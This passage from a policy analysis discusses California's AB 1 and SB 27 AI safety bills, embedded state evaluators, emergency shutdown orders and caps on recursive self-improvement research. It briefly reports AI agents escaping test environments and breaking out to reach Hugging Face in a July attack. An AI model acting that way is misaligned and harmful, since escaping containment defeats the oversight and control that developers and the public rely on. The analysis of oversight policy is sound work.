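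| Emergency powers | None | State can order containment or disclosure |

An embedded evaluator would be an independent expert working inside a large developer. The July attack shows why someone might want one there all year. According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before they reached Hugging Face. An evaluator on site could have noticed this as it happened, while a yearly auditor would have seen records of it afterwards, if the company had kept them.

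The state, not the developer, would assign the evaluators. This would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses its auditor and the auditor hopes to be hired again. The state would also have to find people who understand frontier models and do not already work for a developer. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits. If there were too few evaluators, or if they came to depend on developers' goodwill, the state would pay for audits and still have to trust developers, as it does now.

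AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. A separate section covers emergency shutdown. Because the office could act without waiting for a lawsuit, California would come closer to having the European Commission's power to keep a model off the market.

AB 1 would also strengthen whistleblower protections, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and rewrite the penalties, which SB 53 caps at $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as SB 53 with "actual enforcement". He strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it first.

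### SB 27: limits on AI research

State senator Josh Becker introduced the more radical bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Like SB 1047, SB 53 and AB 1, it deals with how carefully a company develops its models, but it also deals with how fast the company develops them.

The worry behind it is that AI models now do much of the work of building better ones. If each generation speeds up the next, companies could lose the ability to check what they are building before they build its successor. The bill has four main parts:

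1. **Monthly reports.** Large developers would publish how they divide computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures.
2. **A cap.** The state would limit the share of computing power that a developer could devote to recursive self-improvement.
3. **A delay.** A developer would have to wait before using a new model internally to help build others.
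4. **A minimum for safety.** The state could require a developer to spend a certain share of its computing power on reducing risks.

The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the delay every quarter. Mowshowitz reads the bill as also allowing overall speed limits and absolute limits on how capable models may become. Before imposing limits, the state would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, but he did not name them. He also said the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided.

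A hypothetical example shows why the quarterly review would be needed. Suppose a developer has a million chips and the state caps self-improvement research at 20 per cent of them, or 200,000 chips. If the developer has 2.5 million chips a year later, the same cap allows 500,000, so this research could more than double without a breach. To hold it at 200,000 chips, the state would have to lower the cap to 8 per cent.

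Capping the share of chips used for this research also favours whoever has the most. A rival with a tenth as many could use only 20,000, so the leader would stay ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, who comments on AI under that name, had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of the fractional caps but supported other provisions.

A developer that can build a new generation of models every four months can build three a year. If it were required to wait two months before using each new model to help build the next, the cycle would take six months and it could build two a year. More chips would not directly shorten the wait, though they might shorten the other four months.

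Enforcing either limit would require a workable definition of self-improvement research. An AI agent that fixes a bug in a company's training software is helping to build the next model, but it is also doing ordinary programming. A definition broad enough to cover that work would capture much of what a developer does each day, while a narrower one would let the developer avoid the limit by relabelling its research. Independent evaluators could detect crude relabelling, but the cap's effect would still depend on the definition.

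SB 11 would go further by imposing an outright moratorium, and Mowshowitz believes SB 13 would build on AB 1. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Bonta also supports proposals on developer liability and on the sale of sensitive personal data for training AI.

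### What comes back from SB 1047

| Element | SB 1047 in 2024 | Bills of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly auditor hired by the developer | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
| Risk assessment | Before release, and before any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance | Before internal use and release |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
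| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | State could order it in an emergency |
| Liability | Attorney general may seek damages for harm | In a separate bill |
| Pace of AI research | No limits | Caps, delays and minimum safety spending |

Most of what Newsom vetoed has returned, usually in a stronger form. The possible exception is SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 lists compulsory assessments and emergency orders but no such ban. If the final bill omits the ban, a developer might have to identify the danger and report it to an evaluator, and the state would then have to decide whether the danger justified an emergency order.

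The limits on research, the monthly reports on computing power and the state's own evaluators are new. SB 1047 already covered some uses of a model inside a company, but since July legislators have had a real case of a model doing harm during a company's own tests.

### The competitiveness argument returns

The most forceful arguments that strict rules make a place lose its lead now come from Washington. According to Kuang, Trump wants to speed up AI development because of competition from China and has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with the industry on 29 September, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

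In November, the trade association Chamber of Progress, which had warned in 2025 that SB 53 might push development out of California, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the group also hoped for more attention to consumer protection. The group may have changed its view, or it may prefer one national law to a tough Californian one.

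Another objection is that strict rules help the largest companies by keeping smaller rivals out. Mowshowitz rejects this because the bills meaningfully restrict only frontier developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off. That answers the complaint about start-ups but does not fully answer the concern about competition among frontier developers, since a cap on shares of computing power would preserve the leader's advantage.

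Supporters of the bills now cite competition as a reason for stricter rules. Becker blames the race between companies for "nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside him, said that companies skip basic precautions because they will not risk falling behind. If this is right, a rule that binds all the leading developers would let each of them take precautions without falling behind the others, which none can do alone. This situation is the middle case in Han and colleagues' model of the race, in which every developer cuts corners although all would be better off staying safe.

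Bonta argues that California has a particular responsibility to lead because the industry is based there. In 2024, Newsom cited the same concentration of companies as a reason for caution. Government Operations Secretary Nick Maduros, whose agency wrote the November report, called safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin". Common Dreams' *California Moves to Rein In Runaway AI Development 'While There's Still Time'* (2026) quotes one legislator as saying that the state "must lead in ensuring that humans remain in control of AI".

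The competitiveness argument against AB 1 is not much stronger than it was against SB 53. Hiring evaluators and reporting faster would cost money, but the largest developers can afford it, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 anyway. As with SB 53, developers could not easily avoid the requirements by moving their headquarters.

SB 27 is a harder case because its purpose is to slow development. Mowshowitz, who supports it, writes that it can "seriously slow down capabilities progress" and is meant to. Its supporters therefore have to accept the first two premises of the competitiveness argument, that the rules are costly and that they slow development, and dispute the others. They can argue that slower progress would be worth losing some of the lead, but they also need to address developers beyond the state's reach, such as a Chinese company with no business in California, which could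 continue at full speed.

Research is also easier to move than customers. A safety test required for selling a model in California applies wherever the company builds the model. A cap on research would apply as widely only if it covered a developer's computing power everywhere, including data centres in other states, and a developer would probably challenge that in court. If the cap covered only research done in California, a company could move the work elsewhere and keep its Californian customers. The warning that strict rules would drive AI development out of the state was weak in 2024, but it would be much stronger against a badly drafted SB 27.

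The December bills had yet to go through committee, which is when companies usually send their detailed objections. In 2024 and 2025, the most important changes came in the summer. Several employees of AI companies have already welcomed the new bills. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe supports both AB 1 and SB 27, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them. They were speaking for themselves, however, and a company that asked for a narrow reporting rule in August might not support a limit on its research.

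### Why California changed course

The incidents are the best explanation for the timing. Newsom issued his order within two months of the attack and specifically asked for reports on losses of control. The November announcement cited dozens of escapes from test environments. Bauer-Kahan presents AB 1 as a response to what SB 53 missed. The attack provided the evidence of real danger that opponents of SB 1047 had asked for.

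But the move towards stricter rules had started before the attack. Illinois had passed its audit requirement in May, and Webster (2026), in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, reported that California lawmakers were already promoting two bills on independent assessments in June. Even without the attack, California would quite possibly have brought back some form of outside checking. A serious proposal to limit AI research is much harder to imagine without it, and Mowshowitz says SB 27 would have been well outside mainstream debate a year earlier.

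Kuang attributes Newsom's change to growing public alarm. The hacks frightened people, so the effect of public opinion is hard to separate from the effect of the incidents themselves. The alarm also grew in early September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans" and former colleagues agreed. Public opinion probably determined how quickly politicians reacted rather than which rules they chose.

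AI developers' changes of position removed an obstacle to stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and several industry leaders endorsed the idea. Legislators who heard in 2024 that strict rules would ruin California's AI industry could now reply that its leaders wanted to slow down. The companies' support also helped Newsom, who had been unwilling to put heavy duties on them. By late October, legislators were questioning AI executives at a hearing and calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

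Newsom gives federal inaction as his main reason for acting at state level. This is a good reason for a state law, but it does little to explain why California moved back towards stricter rules, because Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by 2024 either. In his veto message that year, he wrote that California might need to act alone if Congress did not act. The federal government was also more active by December 2026 than Newsom suggested. Three strict bills were before Congress, and the White House had set a deadline for developers to hire auditors.

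Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and Johnson reports that Newsom promoted the recommendations as a model for state laws during a visit to Washington. His ambition may well explain the publicity and the attacks on Trump. But it would have led him to support stricter rules only if he thought voters wanted them, so this explanation depends on the public alarm. It also cannot explain why Bonta sued or why the Speaker put his name to AB 1.

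Newsom risked less by changing his position than he would have by signing SB 1047. His term ends in January 2027, before the Legislature can vote on the December bills, so he will not have to decide whether to sign them. That decision will fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, whom Adler has urged to make SB 27 and the other bills a priority. A bill that becomes law in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it an urgency measure. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, so it could arrive before the bills take effect.
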